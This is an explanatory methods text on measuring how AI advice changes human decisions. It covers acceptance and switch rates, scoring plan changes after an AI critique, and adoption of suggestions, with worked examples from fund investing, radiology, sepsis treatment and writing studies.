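The 40% are the people the advice could have moved towards the AI's label, and it seems to have moved 12 of every 40. This calculation assumes that the advice moved nobody away from the label. If it drove 3 people in 100 away, then 15 must have moved towards the label to leave 28 still disagreeing, and the true acceptance rate among those who initially disagreed is 15 out of 40, or 37.5%.

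The formula fails when everyone in the control group agrees with the AI, because the denominator is zero. It gives a negative result when more people disagree with advice than without it. Berger and colleagues set the rate to zero in both cases. They also set ratios above 1 to zero, treating them as a further sign that people had moved away from the AI. With the disagreement shares used here, a ratio above 1 is impossible because the share of advised people who disagree can't be negative, so such values must come from the way the change was coded. Setting them to zero is also unusual, since *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* truncates its ratios for numerical forecasts to the range from 0 to 1, which turns a value above 1 into full acceptance.

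They then average the rates over the cases in each data set, separately for correct and incorrect advice. Four invented cases show what the zeros do to an average:

| Case | Disagree without AI | Disagree with AI | Rate before zeroing | Rate after zeroing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 28% | 30% | 30% |
| B | 20% | 10% | 50% | 50% |
| C | 20% | 30% | −50% | 0% |
| D | 0% | 0% | undefined | 0% |
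| Average | | | 10% (A to C) | 20% |

Setting case C to zero raises the average because it discards movement away from the AI while keeping all movement towards it. Setting case D to zero lowers the average because it adds a zero for a case in which there was nothing to accept. Leaving out case D but still setting case C to zero would give an average of 27%. Dividing the sum of all the changes by the total initial disagreement would instead give (80 − 68) / 80, or 15%.

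The upward bias can be large when few people judge each case. In the hotel-review data, only about five people in each group judged a given review. Suppose the advice has no effect and 40% of people disagree with the AI whether or not they see its label. With five people in each group, chance will often make the advised group seem to agree with the AI more than the other group, and equally often less. Setting the negative results to zero then produces an average inferred acceptance of about 22%. With 90 people in each group, it would still be about 7%. Adding up the changes before dividing avoids most of this problem, because increases and decreases can cancel out.

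Across all ten data sets, Berger and colleagues estimate that people adopted correct advice in 34% of the cases where they had disagreed with it. The zeros could have raised or lowered this figure, depending on how many cases of each kind the four data sets contain. Berger and colleagues' main result, that separate judgments were more accurate than ordinary advice, comes from the final answers and doesn't depend on the inferred rates.

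### Inferring unaided choices with a model

Tejeda and colleagues apply similar reasoning to individual users. They had 60 people sort blurred pictures into 16 categories, such as dog, truck and oven. Participants sorted blocks of 48 pictures with AI advice on the screen from the start, and 16 pictures without advice before or after each block. The researchers used the answers given without advice to work out how skilled each person was and how hard each picture was. From both, they estimated what the person would have answered without advice on the other pictures.

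They first calculate θ, the probability that a person would classify a picture correctly without help:

$$\log\frac{\theta}{1-\theta} = s \times \text{ability} - \text{difficulty}$$

Here *s* expresses how sharply the picture separates skilled from unskilled people. They then assume that a person keeps an answer that agrees with the AI and otherwise switches to the AI's answer with probability α, the hidden reliance. When the AI is right, the chance of a correct final answer is

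$$P = \theta + (1-\theta)\,\alpha$$

Suppose a woman would get 60% of a certain kind of picture right by herself and gets 72% right with correct advice. Then α is (72 − 60) / (100 − 60), or 30%. This is the same calculation as with a control group, except that her estimated unaided performance replaces the group's performance. Tejeda and colleagues let α vary with the person's confidence, the AI's confidence and the quality of the AI. Participants didn't rate their confidence before seeing the advice, so the researchers have to estimate that confidence too.

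To check the results, they ran a two-stage version with 75 other people and measured how often these participants switched after disagreeing with the AI. In both versions, people relied more on the AI when they were unsure, when it was confident and when it was the more accurate model. The sizes of the effects differed somewhat, and the two-stage results are an imperfect check if answering first makes people less willing to change their answers.

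Tejeda and colleagues assume that all 15 wrong categories are equally likely, so a person who is right 60% of the time should pick any particular wrong category less than 3% of the time. This assumption is a weak point because people and AI models may well confuse the same things, such as a blurred cat and a blurred dog. If the woman chose the AI's wrong category on 20% of such pictures while ignoring its advice, the formula for wrong advice would still put her reliance at about 18%.

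These models also allow only two responses to disagreement with the AI, keeping one's own answer or taking the AI's. An investor who reads a recommendation for a Japanese fund and buys a broader Asian fund has done neither. Portfolios also have no correct answer from which to estimate skill. The approach suits repeated decisions that have fixed options, a known right answer and enough trials without the AI. *Mix and Match* describes a later model that sorts people into types by how they use advice, whereas earlier models often described one average user.

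When an AI's display has a sharp threshold, comparing cases just above and just below it is sometimes a simpler way to detect influence in a one-stage procedure. The veterinary tool flagged findings when their likelihood reached 60%, so findings on either side of that line should be nearly alike except for the flag. Fogliato and colleagues found that the one-stage group reported 48% of the findings just above the line and 20% of those just below it, a gap of 28 points. The two-stage group reported 40% and 25%, a gap of 15 points. The two-stage radiologists had settled nearly all their answers before any flag appeared, so part of their gap probably reflects real differences between the findings. The additional 13 points in the one-stage group are better evidence of the flag's effect.

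### How to record a plan

If a study uses an initial plan, the form should collect a complete plan without suggesting what to choose. Structured fields work best for the choices, with one row for each fund the user intends to buy, sell or keep. If the assistant will critique the plan, the form should also collect the user's reasons as free text beside the rows. The fields should resemble the ordinary trading screen, because a form with, for example, a separate box for every region of the world would encourage people to diversify before the AI had commented.

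A record for the investor with $10,000 might look like this:

| Fund | Planned action | Amount | Confidence (1–5) | Entered at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | Buy | $4,000 | 5 | 14:02 |
| European | Buy | $2,500 | 4 | 14:03 |
| Health care | Buy | $2,500 | 4 | 14:03 |
| Energy | Undecided | up to $1,000 | 2 | 14:05 |

The amounts matter because she could later put $1,000 into the world fund instead of $4,000, and a list of fund names wouldn't show the change. She should also be able to answer "undecided", so that the researcher doesn't mistake a forced guess for a plan that the AI later changed.

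Fields should start empty. In the veterinary study, every finding began at "no" with a likelihood of 0%, and about three quarters of the likelihood estimates stayed at 0%. Fogliato and colleagues could not tell whether the radiologists were certain the finding was absent or hadn't touched the slider. It is also worth asking the user to confirm that the plan is complete.

Confidence helps explain who changes their mind. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) examined 206 trials in which people's first answer differed from the AI's, and found that people who were more confident in their first answer had lower odds of switching to the AI's (odds ratio 0.58, where 1 means no association). The analysis was exploratory and covered only 27 people, but Tejeda and colleagues found an association in the same direction. A confidence rating for each fund is more useful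 than one for the whole portfolio, because the investor may be sure of three funds and doubtful about the fourth. A second rating after the investor sees the AI's output can also show a change in confidence when the choice stays the same.

Finally, the software should lock the plan before it displays any AI output, and it should record the time of each entry, of that display, and of each later trade. These times prove that the plan came first. They also show how long the user spent on the plan and how long she had to reconsider it, so the researcher can give a comparison group the same amount of time.

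## Scoring how far a plan changed after a critique

After the software locks the investor's plan and records her trades, the researcher can compare the two. Plan deviation is the simplest comparison, but it misses several kinds of change and doesn't show whether a change was related to the critique. Other scores detect more of the changes. To connect the changes to the critique, someone has to read the AI's comments and compare them with what the investor did.

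### Additions and removals

Let *P* be the set of items in the initial plan and *F* the set of items the user finally chose. Plan deviation is the number of items in *F* but not in *P*, divided by the number of items in *F*:

$$\text{plan deviation} = \frac{|F \setminus P|}{|F|}$$

Suppose an investor plans to buy five funds, so *P* = {A, B, C, D, E}. After the critique she replaces D and E with two new funds, F1 and F2, so *F* = {A, B, C, F1, F2}. Two of her five final choices were not in the plan, so plan deviation is 2/5, or 40%. If she instead drops D and E without replacing them, *F* = {A, B, C}. Plan deviation is then 0% because all three funds were in the plan, even though she gave up two of her five planned purchases. A critic could therefore score zero with every user even if it were very good at talking people out of bad purchases.

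The easiest repair is to report additions and removals separately: two added and two removed in the first version of the example, none added and two removed in the second. A researcher who needs a single number can use the *Jaccard distance*, which is the share of all the items on either list that are not on both:

$$\text{Jaccard distance} = 1 - \frac{|P \cap F|}{|P \cup F|}$$

When she replaces D and E, the two lists contain seven different funds and share three, so the distance is 4/7, or 57%. When she only drops them, the lists contain five different funds and share three, so the distance is 2/5, or 40%.

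Jaccard distance counts a replacement as two changes, so the same trades score 57% here and 40% on plan deviation. A Jaccard figure from one study therefore can't be compared directly with the 23% plan deviation that Reicherts and colleagues found. Jaccard distance also doesn't show whether the plan grew or shrank. Adding two funds to a plan of three scores 40%, and so does dropping two from a plan of five. Studies that use it should therefore report the separate counts as well.

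All these scores depend on what the researcher treats as an item. Reicherts and colleagues define their measure slightly differently in two places, as the number of funds in the final trades that were not part of the plan (methods section) and as the number of investment decisions that differed from the plan (results section). If a person plans to sell a fund and then buys more of it, this is a change only under the second definition, because the fund was already in the plan. ExtendAI's users could propose sales and reductions as well as purchases, so it is safer to define an item as a fund plus an action, such as "sell A".

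Vague plans cause a similar difficulty. Some of ExtendAI's users wrote about general strategies and sectors as well as particular funds, while others named only funds. If someone writes "something in clean energy" and then buys the clean-energy fund, the purchase could reasonably count as inside or outside the plan, so the researcher should choose a rule before looking at the trades. Funds that the user marked as undecided also need a rule. If an investor lists three firm purchases and one undecided fund and then buys all four, her plan deviation is 25% if undecided funds count as outside the plan and 0% if they count as inside it.

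### Amounts and order

A user can also change a plan substantially without adding or removing anything. Suppose the investor meant to put 20% of her money into each of the five funds but finally puts 60% into A and 10% into each of the others. Plan deviation and Jaccard distance are both zero. A measure based on amounts catches the change. If *p<sub>i</sub>* is the share of the money she planned to put into fund *i* and *f<sub>i</sub>* is the share she finally put into it, then

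$$\text{share of money moved} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i |f_i - p_i|$$

Fund A gains 40 percentage points and the other four lose 10 each, for a total change of 80 points. The formula halves this to 40% because each dollar that moves is counted twice, as a loss in one fund and a gain in another.

The table applies every measure to the three versions of the example. All of them start from five equal shares.

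| What the investor does | Added | Removed | Plan deviation | Jaccard distance | Money moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces D and E with F1 and F2, in equal shares | 2 | 2 | 40% | 57% | 40% |
| Drops D and E and splits their money equally among A, B and C | 0 | 2 | 0% | 40% | 40% |
| Keeps all five funds but puts 60% into A | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 40% |

She moves the same share of her money each time, yet plan deviation is zero in two of the three rows.

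The percentages must add up to 100% both before and after. If the investor drops D and E and leaves the money uninvested, the researcher needs to include cash, which rises from 0% to 40%. Otherwise the formula would give 20% instead of 40%. It also helps to ignore very small differences, which can come from rounding rather than a change of mind. For example, someone who plans to spend $2,000 on a fund priced at $150 a share can buy only 13 whole shares, for $1,950.

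The item counts are still needed because large holdings dominate the amounts moved. If a comment persuades the investor to put 2% of her money into an Asian fund for the first time, the share moved is only 2%, though she may have thought harder about that purchase than about any other.

For some plans the order matters as well. Suppose a doctor plans an X-ray, an ultrasound, a CT scan and a biopsy, in that order. An AI comments that the ultrasound involves no radiation and might settle the diagnosis, so the doctor moves it to the front. The set of tests hasn't changed, so every measure based on sets gives zero. *Edit distance* is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one list into the other. Moving the ultrasound takes two edits, a deletion from second place and an insertion in first place. Dividing by the four tests gives 50%. Some versions of edit distance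 count a swap of neighbours as one edit, which would give 25%, so a paper should state which version it uses.

Edit distance is also better than comparing the lists position by position. If the doctor moves the X-ray from first place to last, every position holds a different test, but the edit distance is only two because the other three tests stay in the same order. Edit distance would be a mistake for funds that someone buys on a single afternoon, because it would count listing them in a different order as a change.

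### Critics before language models

None of these scores reflects what the critique was like, and critiques differ a good deal. Researchers were building software critics decades before large language models. *Critiquing systems for decision support* (Irandoust, 2006), a review for Canada's defence research agency, traces the word "critic" for such programs to 1986. A critic takes a description of the problem and the user's own solution. The expert systems of the period took only the description and returned a complete answer, which users had to accept or reject although they had not helped produce it and might not fully understand it. Researchers built critics for tasks including anaesthesia, kitchen design and the placement of antennas on military ships. The most familiar examples are spelling and grammar checkers.

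Irandoust distinguishes two ways for a critic to evaluate a plan. A *comparative* critic works out its own solution, compares it with the user's and reports the differences. ATTENDING, a system for anaesthesia, broke the user's plan into goals and subgoals and evaluated each with its own solution generator. An *analytical* critic checks the user's plan against rules without producing its own solution. JANUS had rules about undesirable arrangements of kitchen units, but it could not identify every possible problem. ExtendAI is closer to an analytical critic, because it commented on the user's plan without building its own portfolio.

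The type of critic affects how to interpret a change of plan. Irandoust points out that comparative critics may lead users to make their work more like the system's, which suits training but may hamper creativity or promote overconfidence elsewhere. These critics may also flag a good plan just because it differs from the system's. A plan deviation of 40% after such a critique could mean that the user rethought the problem or copied the system's answer.

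If the software saves its own solution, the researcher can check whether the user moved towards it. Suppose a comparative critic's solution for the investor was {A, B, C, F1, F3}. The Jaccard distance between her original plan and that solution was 57%. Her final set, {A, B, C, F1, F2}, shares four of six funds with it, so the distance fell to 33%. She moved towards the system's portfolio without adopting it entirely. An analytical critic provides no such solution, so the researcher has to work from its individual comments.

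Critics also differ in when they comment. ExtendAI waited for a complete plan and commented once. If a critic comments while the user works, as a spelling checker does, there is no complete plan from before the critique to use as a baseline, because the user responds to early comments before finishing. The researcher then needs a copy of the plan from just before each comment and has to score the changes after each comment separately.

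The early research also included controlled tests. In *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)*, Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (1995) studied medical technologists who identify antibodies in blood before transfusions, because a patient's antibodies can attack donated red cells. They compared a group using AIDA, a critiquing expert system, with a control group that had no decision support. Across four test cases, the AIDA group had a significantly lower misdiagnosis rate.

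That is better evidence that a critic helped than any of the ExtendAI figures, because the study had an unaided group and each case had a right answer. AIDA evidently worked on at least one narrow diagnostic task, although Irandoust reports doubts about whether critics suit medical diagnosis, on the grounds that the necessary knowledge is complex and vague. But a misdiagnosis rate doesn't measure influence. Suppose one critic gets a technologist to change a single step, which corrects an error, while another gets her to change that step and nine harmless ones. Both lead to the same diagnosis, but the second has far more effect on her work. Nobody can calculate an error rate for the investor, because the portfolio has no correct version.

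### Matching changes to comments

Reicherts and colleagues counted every unplanned trade toward plan deviation, even if ExtendAI had written nothing relevant to it. A more informative analysis starts by dividing the critique into separate comments. This is fairly easy with ExtendAI, which inserted its feedback in bold into the user's own text. For each comment, a person known as a coder records which part of the plan it concerns, what change it advises, if any, and whether it names a specific option. The researcher then checks whether that part of the plan changed in the advised direction.

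Coders should identify the suggestions in the critique without seeing the final trades. A coder who knows that the investor dropped fund D will be tempted to read a neutral remark about D as advice to drop it.

Suppose the investor who replaced D and E had received four comments:

| Comment | Change advised | What she did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and D hold mostly the same American technology companies | Reduce A or D | Dropped D | Changed as advised |
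| Nothing in the plan invests in Asia | Add something Asian | Bought F1, an Asian fund | Changed as advised |
| B is a sensible core holding | None | Kept B | Nothing to score |
| How would you feel if energy prices fell? | None stated | Dropped E, an energy fund | Changed, but no direction advised |
| No comment | – | Bought F2, a fund of small companies | Change without a comment |

Two comments advised a change and she followed both, so the critic's success rate is 100%. But she made four changes, two additions and two removals, and only two match the advice, so the researcher can trace 50% of her changes to the critique. The success rate is more useful to a designer who wants to improve the comments, and the 50% figure to a researcher who wants to know how much of the revision came from the AI.

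The question about energy prices probably influenced her decision to drop E. The coder still shouldn't count it as advice she followed, because someone could also have called it a response to the question if she had kept E or bought more of it. The critique may also have contributed to F2, since dropping D and E left her with money to spend. But she might have dropped D on second thoughts even without the critique. To estimate how often that happens, the researcher can write comments on a control group's plans and keep them hidden, like the hidden lists for a recommender, then count how many of the group's revisions go in the advised direction.

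Coders also need to know what following a comment would look like. Irandoust's review lists design critics by purpose. A *completeness* critic reminds users of something missing, so following it should produce an addition. An *optimisation* critic suggests better values, which for a portfolio means different amounts, so only the share of money moved will show the change. An *alternative* critic prompts the user to consider another option, so a user who considers the option and turns it down has still followed the comment. A *consistency* critic points out contradictions, which users can resolve in more than one way. An investor who calls herself cautious but plans to put half her money into one industry could change the plan, or she could decide that she isn't so cautious after all. A researcher would have to ask for her reasons again to detect the second response, because her trades would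 stay the same.

Comments that name a specific option need a separate label. ExtendAI's critiques occasionally named a fund, and when a user buys a fund named this way, the purchase raises plan deviation and is also an adopted suggestion. The researcher should calculate the results with and without these comments. Otherwise, a critic could appear influential only because it sometimes recommended options. Some older systems deliberately combined critique and recommendation. For example, one planning tool for the San Francisco Water Department commented on the user's plan and also offered its own solutions as alternatives.

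Since coding involves judgment, at least two people should code the same comments independently. Suppose two coders decide whether each of 100 comments advises a change. Both say yes to 45 comments, both say no to 35, and they disagree about 20, so they agree 80% of the time. But some of that agreement would occur by chance. One coder said yes to 60 comments and the other to 50, so if they had handed out their labels at random at those rates, they would have agreed on 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 50%. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

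$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}} = \frac{0.80 - 0.50}{1 - 0.50} = 0.60$$

A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and 1 means perfect agreement. Correcting for chance matters most when nearly all the comments are of one kind. If both coders say yes to 90% of comments at random, they will agree 82% of the time.

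Coders usually settle their disagreements by discussion, but the published kappa should use their labels from before that discussion. Calculating the final result separately from each coder's labels also shows whether the disagreements make a practical difference. A low kappa can mean that the instructions were poor or that the comments were vague. If two trained readers can't tell what a comment advises, the user may not have known either.

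### When a plan needs no change

One objection to all of these scores is that a good plan doesn't need changing, so grading critics by plan deviation gives low marks to a critic whose users plan well. A score near zero can mean that the plan was sound, the user ignored the critique, or the critique contained nothing to act on.

The interviews in the fund study include examples of each. Some participants had plans that left ExtendAI little to improve, and the research assistant dismissed criticism of his plan as noise. Another participant typed out the intended trades and was told only that they were a good idea. Someone else received comments on the chosen funds but did not know what to do instead.

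More data can separate these cases. Independent judges can rate each plan before the AI comments on it. Even though there may be no ideal portfolio, they can identify clear weaknesses, such as two funds that hold nearly the same companies when a cautious investor wants to diversify. The coded comments show whether the critique advised any change. The software can record how long the critique stayed on the screen and whether the user then opened the details of the funds it discussed. The researcher can also ask users to accept or reject each comment and give a reason, though this will make some people think about comments they would otherwise have skipped.

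| Reason for a low score | Plan before the critique | Comments advising a change | Signs of attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound plan | Few weaknesses | Few | Could be high or low |
| Empty critique | Clear weaknesses | Few, or too vague to act on | Could be high or low |
| Ignored critique | Clear weaknesses | Several relevant ones | Low |
| Advice considered and rejected | Could be strong or weak | Several | High, often with a reason |

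Asking users whether the critique affected them is not enough. Reicherts and colleagues believe ExtendAI worked so subtly that people often didn't recognise its contribution. If so, some participants who said the feedback gave them nothing were mistaken, but we can't tell which ones from their answers alone.

A sound plan and an empty critique are the hardest cases to tell apart, because the critic says little in both. One way to separate them is to test the critic on plans with known faults, which requires no participants. The researcher could take 50 sound plans, make a copy of each with two overlapping technology funds in it, and run the critic on all 100. If the critic points out the overlap in 45 of the faulty plans and wrongly reports overlap in only two of the sound ones, the lack of a warning about overlap is good evidence that a plan has none. If it catches only ten, a user who received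 no warning may have had a faulty plan and a poor critic.

The researcher can then restrict the score to people who were advised to change something. Suppose 40 investors use a critic, 15 of them receive at least one comment that advises a change, and nine of those 15 make a change that was advised. That is 22.5% of all users, but 60% of those who received such advice. The 60% is a better measure of how persuasive the comments were, but a critic can raise it by mentioning only the most glaring faults, so the researcher must also report how many people received advice.

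## Counting the suggestions a user takes up

When an AI explicitly recommends options, a researcher can count how many of them appear among the user's final choices without having to interpret the advice. Deciding what to divide that count by is harder, because the same session can score 17% or 75% depending on the divisor.

### Four measures and their denominators

Suppose an AI suggests four funds to an investor. She makes six trades, buying three of the suggested funds and three others. *Suggestion adoption* divides the three matches by her six trades, which gives 50%. *Acceptance rate* divides them by the AI's four suggestions, which gives 75%.

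Someone who worries that AI systems are choosing people's investments will want the first figure, since it describes her portfolio. A designer who wants to know whether the suggestions were any good will want the second. The length of the list connects them:

$$\text{adoption} = \text{acceptance} \times \frac{\text{number of suggestions}}{\text{number of final choices}}$$

A longer list therefore tends to raise adoption and lower acceptance. If the AI had suggested ten funds and four of her six trades had matched, adoption would be 67% and acceptance 40%. In the fund study, adoption was 45%. An average of 2.7 trades matched the suggestions, and no list had more than four funds, so acceptance was at least two thirds, provided that nobody split one suggestion into several trades.

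If the investor had written down a plan beforehand that already included the world and health-care funds, only the Japanese fund would be a new idea she took from the AI.

| Question | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| What share of her trades had the AI suggested? | 3 of 6 | 50% |
| What share of the suggestions did she take up? | 3 of 4 | 75% |
| What share of her trades were suggestions from outside her plan? | 1 of 6 | 17% |
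| What share of the suggestions from outside her plan did she take up? | 1 of 2 | 50% |

The AI can also change the total number of choices a user makes, which is the denominator of the adoption score. In the column-picking study by Narechania and colleagues, people without guidance selected a median of 6 columns, and people who received suggestions from an unnamed source selected a median of 10.5. Someone who keeps six choices of her own and adds four suggested ones has an adoption score of 40%, although the suggestions didn't replace any of her choices. Papers should therefore report the counts as well as the percentages.

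When the user picks a single answer, as in a diagnosis, researchers usually count how often the user's final answer matches the AI's over many decisions. Two measures are common, and *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for both. *Agreement fraction* is the share of all decisions that end in a match, while *switch fraction* is the share among only those decisions in which the user and the AI first disagreed.

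Suppose a doctor reads 100 scans before seeing the AI's answers, and her initial answers match the AI's on 80 of them. She switches to the AI's answer on 5 of the other 20, so her agreement fraction is 85% and her switch fraction is 25%. On 100 harder scans, her initial answers differ from the AI's on 60, and she switches on 15 of those. Her switch fraction is still 25%, but her agreement fraction falls to 55% because her initial answers matched the AI's less often.

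If *d* is the rate of initial disagreement and *s* the switch fraction, then

$$\text{agreement fraction} = 1 - d\,(1 - s)$$

This assumes that people don't abandon an answer once the AI has confirmed it. *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024) supports the assumption, since participants almost never changed a first response that matched the AI's prediction.

The agreement fraction and the switch fraction can rank the same tasks in opposite orders. *More Isn't Always Better* reports both for three prediction tasks in which people saw advice from several AIs. When the AIs were most divided, the agreement fractions were 53%, 61% and 67%, while the switch fractions were 30%, 28% and 21%. People probably disagreed with the advice more often at first in the first task than in the last. The switch fractions differ little compared with the spread between participants, so the exact reversal may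 be partly luck. Still, anyone who read only the agreement fractions would conclude that the AIs had the most influence in the task where people switched least.

The weakness of switch fraction is its small denominator. A person who disagrees with the AI twice can only score 0%, 50% or 100%. Someone who never disagrees has no score, so *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* leaves reliance undefined when the human and AI recommendations are the same. In one task in *More Isn't Always Better*, when the AIs were unanimous, agreement fraction averaged 94% with a standard deviation of 6 points, while switch fraction averaged 67% with a standard deviation of 35 points.

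Researchers also use similar names for different ratios. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) defines a "switching rate" as the probability that AI assistance changes the user's decision, with all decisions in the denominator. The doctor's switching rate is 5% on the easy scans and 15% on the hard ones, though her switch fraction is 25% on both. Berger and colleagues call the switch fraction an "acceptance rate", meaning the share of disagreements in which people took the AI's answer. It helps to check the denominator before comparing figures from two papers.

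Most researchers who study appropriate reliance can calculate a switch fraction. Of the 22 such studies that Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, 20 used the two-stage procedure, which records the first answer needed for the calculation.

### Matches that the advice did not cause

Some matches are coincidental. An investor who picks six of 31 funds at random will pick, on average, 6 × 4/31, or about 0.8, of an AI's four suggestions. Her expected adoption score is 13% even if she never sees the suggestions.

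Shared good sense adds to this overlap, as it does between judges and human advisors. The study by Narechania and colleagues shows how large the effect could be. They judged 14 of the 33 columns in their data set relevant to the task, and built a list of ten suggestions from seven relevant columns and three irrelevant ones. Without seeing the list, a user who picked columns at random would make 10/33 of her choices from it, or 30%, while a user skilled enough to pick only relevant columns would make 7/14, or 50%. The skilled user would look more dependent on the AI, though neither had received any advice.

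*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) used hospital records to test an AI that recommends treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors have to decide how much fluid to give and whether to add vasopressors, which raise blood pressure. The AI finds the 100 most similar past patients, groups them by treatment and recommends the treatment with the lowest death rate.

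The AI's recommendations matched the doctors' choices in 67.6% of fluid decisions and 90.5% of vasopressor decisions in the records of 6,928 patients whose doctors had never seen its output. Both must therefore have matched together at least 58% of the time. If a hospital had introduced this AI and measured an agreement fraction of 60%, the AI might have had no influence.

The overlap also depends on the cases. Among patients for whom the AI found many plausible treatments, the match rate fell to 58.6% for fluids and 74.6% for vasopressors. A study of difficult cases therefore can't use a baseline from ordinary patients.

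### The sepsis experiment

Sivaraman and colleagues collected a baseline on difficult cases in their second study, an experiment with 228 American critical care physicians in late 2025. They preregistered it, publishing their plan for the main analysis before collecting the data. They wrote six case descriptions based on real patients, and chose complicated cases because the AI's estimated advantage over doctors had disappeared in most kinds of complex case. Each physician worked through four cases and could do two more. For each case, they chose one of 14 to 16 treatments for the next four hours.

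The researchers randomly assigned each physician one of three kinds of advice. *Recommended Treatment* was the single option with the lowest estimated risk of death. *Options to Consider* listed two or three low-risk treatments, and *Options to Avoid* listed one to three high-risk ones. Each physician also handled one randomly selected case without AI advice, as a control.

Five sepsis specialists, who didn't see the AI's output, had already rated every treatment for every case from 1 (most likely to harm the patient) to 7 (most likely to help). Sivaraman and colleagues called the one to four top-rated treatments for each case optimal.

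| | Optimal choices | Optimal choices if physicians had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 47.1% | – |
| Recommended Treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to Consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to Avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

The figures in the last column are simulated. Sivaraman and colleagues took the unaided physicians' choices that agreed with the AI and calculated how many were optimal. The recommendation was therefore poor about two thirds of the time, yet physicians who saw it did much better than the recommendation.

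It is less certain that physicians given the recommendation did better than physicians without AI. Their odds of making an optimal choice were 1.69 times as high. The 95% confidence interval of 1.10 to 2.58 excludes 1, but the *p*-value, adjusted for the number of comparisons, is 0.077, above the usual 0.05 threshold. Only the difference between Recommended Treatment and Options to Avoid was statistically significant. That result is weaker in the analysis the researchers originally planned, which used the full seven-point ratings instead of the share of optimal choices (*p* = 0.049 instead of 0.002).

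The experiment also shows that the raw adoption rate overstates a recommendation's effect. Physicians who saw a recommended treatment chose it 26.8% of the time, but unaided physicians chose the same treatments 8.0% of the time, so the recommendation raised the match rate by 18.8 percentage points. With Options to Consider, the match rate rose from 15.6% to 38.5%. Both figures are higher than for the single recommendation, as one would expect when a physician's choice can match any of two or three treatments.

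For Options to Avoid, following the advice meant choosing a treatment that wasn't on the list. Physicians who saw the list did so in 95.4% of cases, but unaided physicians avoided the same treatments 89.8% of the time. The difference of 5.6 points was not statistically significant.

### Advice adaptation

Physicians in the Recommended Treatment group chose optimally 56.3% of the time but took the recommended treatment only 26.8% of the time, so more than half of their optimal choices (at least 29.5 of the 56.3 percentage points) must have differed from the recommendation. A simple adoption count counts all of these choices as rejections of the advice.

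Sivaraman and colleagues classified treatment choices by placing them on a grid. One side listed fluid options (none, up to a litre, more than a litre, or a diuretic to remove fluid), and the other listed vasopressor options (none, one or several). Some cases also had conditional plans, such as giving a little fluid and starting a vasopressor only if the patient didn't respond. A choice was *mentioned* if the AI had named it. It was *adjacent* if it matched a mentioned plan on one side of the grid and was one step away on the other. For example, if the AI recommended up to a litre of fluid and no vasopressor, then up to a litre with one vasopressor was adjacent. All remaining choices were *other*.

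| Choice | Unaided | With Recommended Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned | 8.0% | 26.8% |
| Adjacent | 33.3% | 33.2% |
| Other | 58.7% | 40.0% |
| Adjacent, in cases with good advice | 48.7% | 21.3% |
| Adjacent, in cases with poor advice | 25.5% | 38.8% |

Over all the cases, the share of choices adjacent to the recommended plan hardly changed, but it fell when the advice was good and rose when it was poor. Physicians who would otherwise have chosen an adjacent plan apparently moved to the recommended one when the advice was good. When it was poor, some seem to have moved towards the recommendation but chosen an adjacent plan. That was often a good decision, because in these cases adjacent plans were far more likely to be optimal than plans further away.

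Sivaraman and colleagues call this *advice adaptation*. The AI's suggestion prompts the user to rethink, and the user chooses something close to the suggestion but different from it. One of their cases was a 63-year-old woman with sepsis from a kidney infection. The share of physicians choosing a conditional plan for her was 24 percentage points higher with the AI's recommendation than without it. The AI couldn't have recommended that plan, because its model didn't include conditional treatments, so an adoption score would have missed the change.

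Seven physicians described the same process, writing that the AI had made them think harder about a case or reassess it. One said it "made me spend more time thinking about the patient". Five of the seven had seen a single recommendation. Physicians shown a single recommendation were also more likely to report that the AI had given them an initial plan or led them to second-guess their own.

The evidence for adaptation is only suggestive. The researchers added this analysis after collecting the data, to explain their main result, and they had only six cases to divide into good and poor advice. The shift in adjacent choices differed significantly between good and poor advice, but much of that difference comes from the fall under good advice. The rise under poor advice, which is what adaptation predicts, was not significant (*p* = 0.09). Physicians also gave no answers before seeing the advice,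 so the study could not show whether any individual moved from a distant plan to a nearby one.

The method is still useful and would suit other decisions. For the investor, a broader Asian fund could count as adjacent to a suggested Japanese fund. As with vague plans, the researcher should decide what counts as adjacent before looking at the trades. The control group matters even more than for exact matches, because a suggestion usually has several neighbours. Unaided physicians chose an option adjacent to the recommended one a third of the time.

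### Partial adoption in writing

Written work has no grid or list of options, and people can borrow an AI's argument without copying a sentence. Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, measured partial adoption by comparing participants' texts with the AI's suggestions. The 47 participants read O. Henry's short story "After Twenty Years" and completed an analytical writing task and a creative one. Each participant had an AI suggestion on the screen for one task but not the other.

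The researchers compared every text with the AI's suggestion for that task, including the texts of people who had never seen it. This is the same idea as comparing a control group's trades with a hidden list, and it is necessary because everyone was writing about the same story. They used four measures:

- Word overlap is the share of all the different words in the two texts that appear in both, or 1 minus the Jaccard distance.
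- The structural measure reduces words to their dictionary forms, labels them as nouns, verbs and so on, and compares the resulting profiles. Since the profiles still contain the words, it partly repeats the first measure.
- Semantic similarity comes from a language model that turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings receive similar lists.
- Sentiment match compares which parts of the two texts are positive, negative or neutral.

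| Similarity to the AI's suggestion | Not shown the suggestion | Shown the suggestion | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 0.093 | 0.108 | 0.050 |
| Structure | 0.025 | 0.042 | 0.029 |
| Meaning | 0.642 | 0.676 | 0.086 |
| Sentiment | 0.040 | 0.092 | 0.004 |

Welzel and Vincent found significant increases in word overlap, structure match and sentiment match with the suggestion. Semantic similarity also rose, but not significantly. They rightly treat all these tests as exploratory. A common correction for running four tests divides the 0.05 threshold by four, and only the sentiment result would then be significant.

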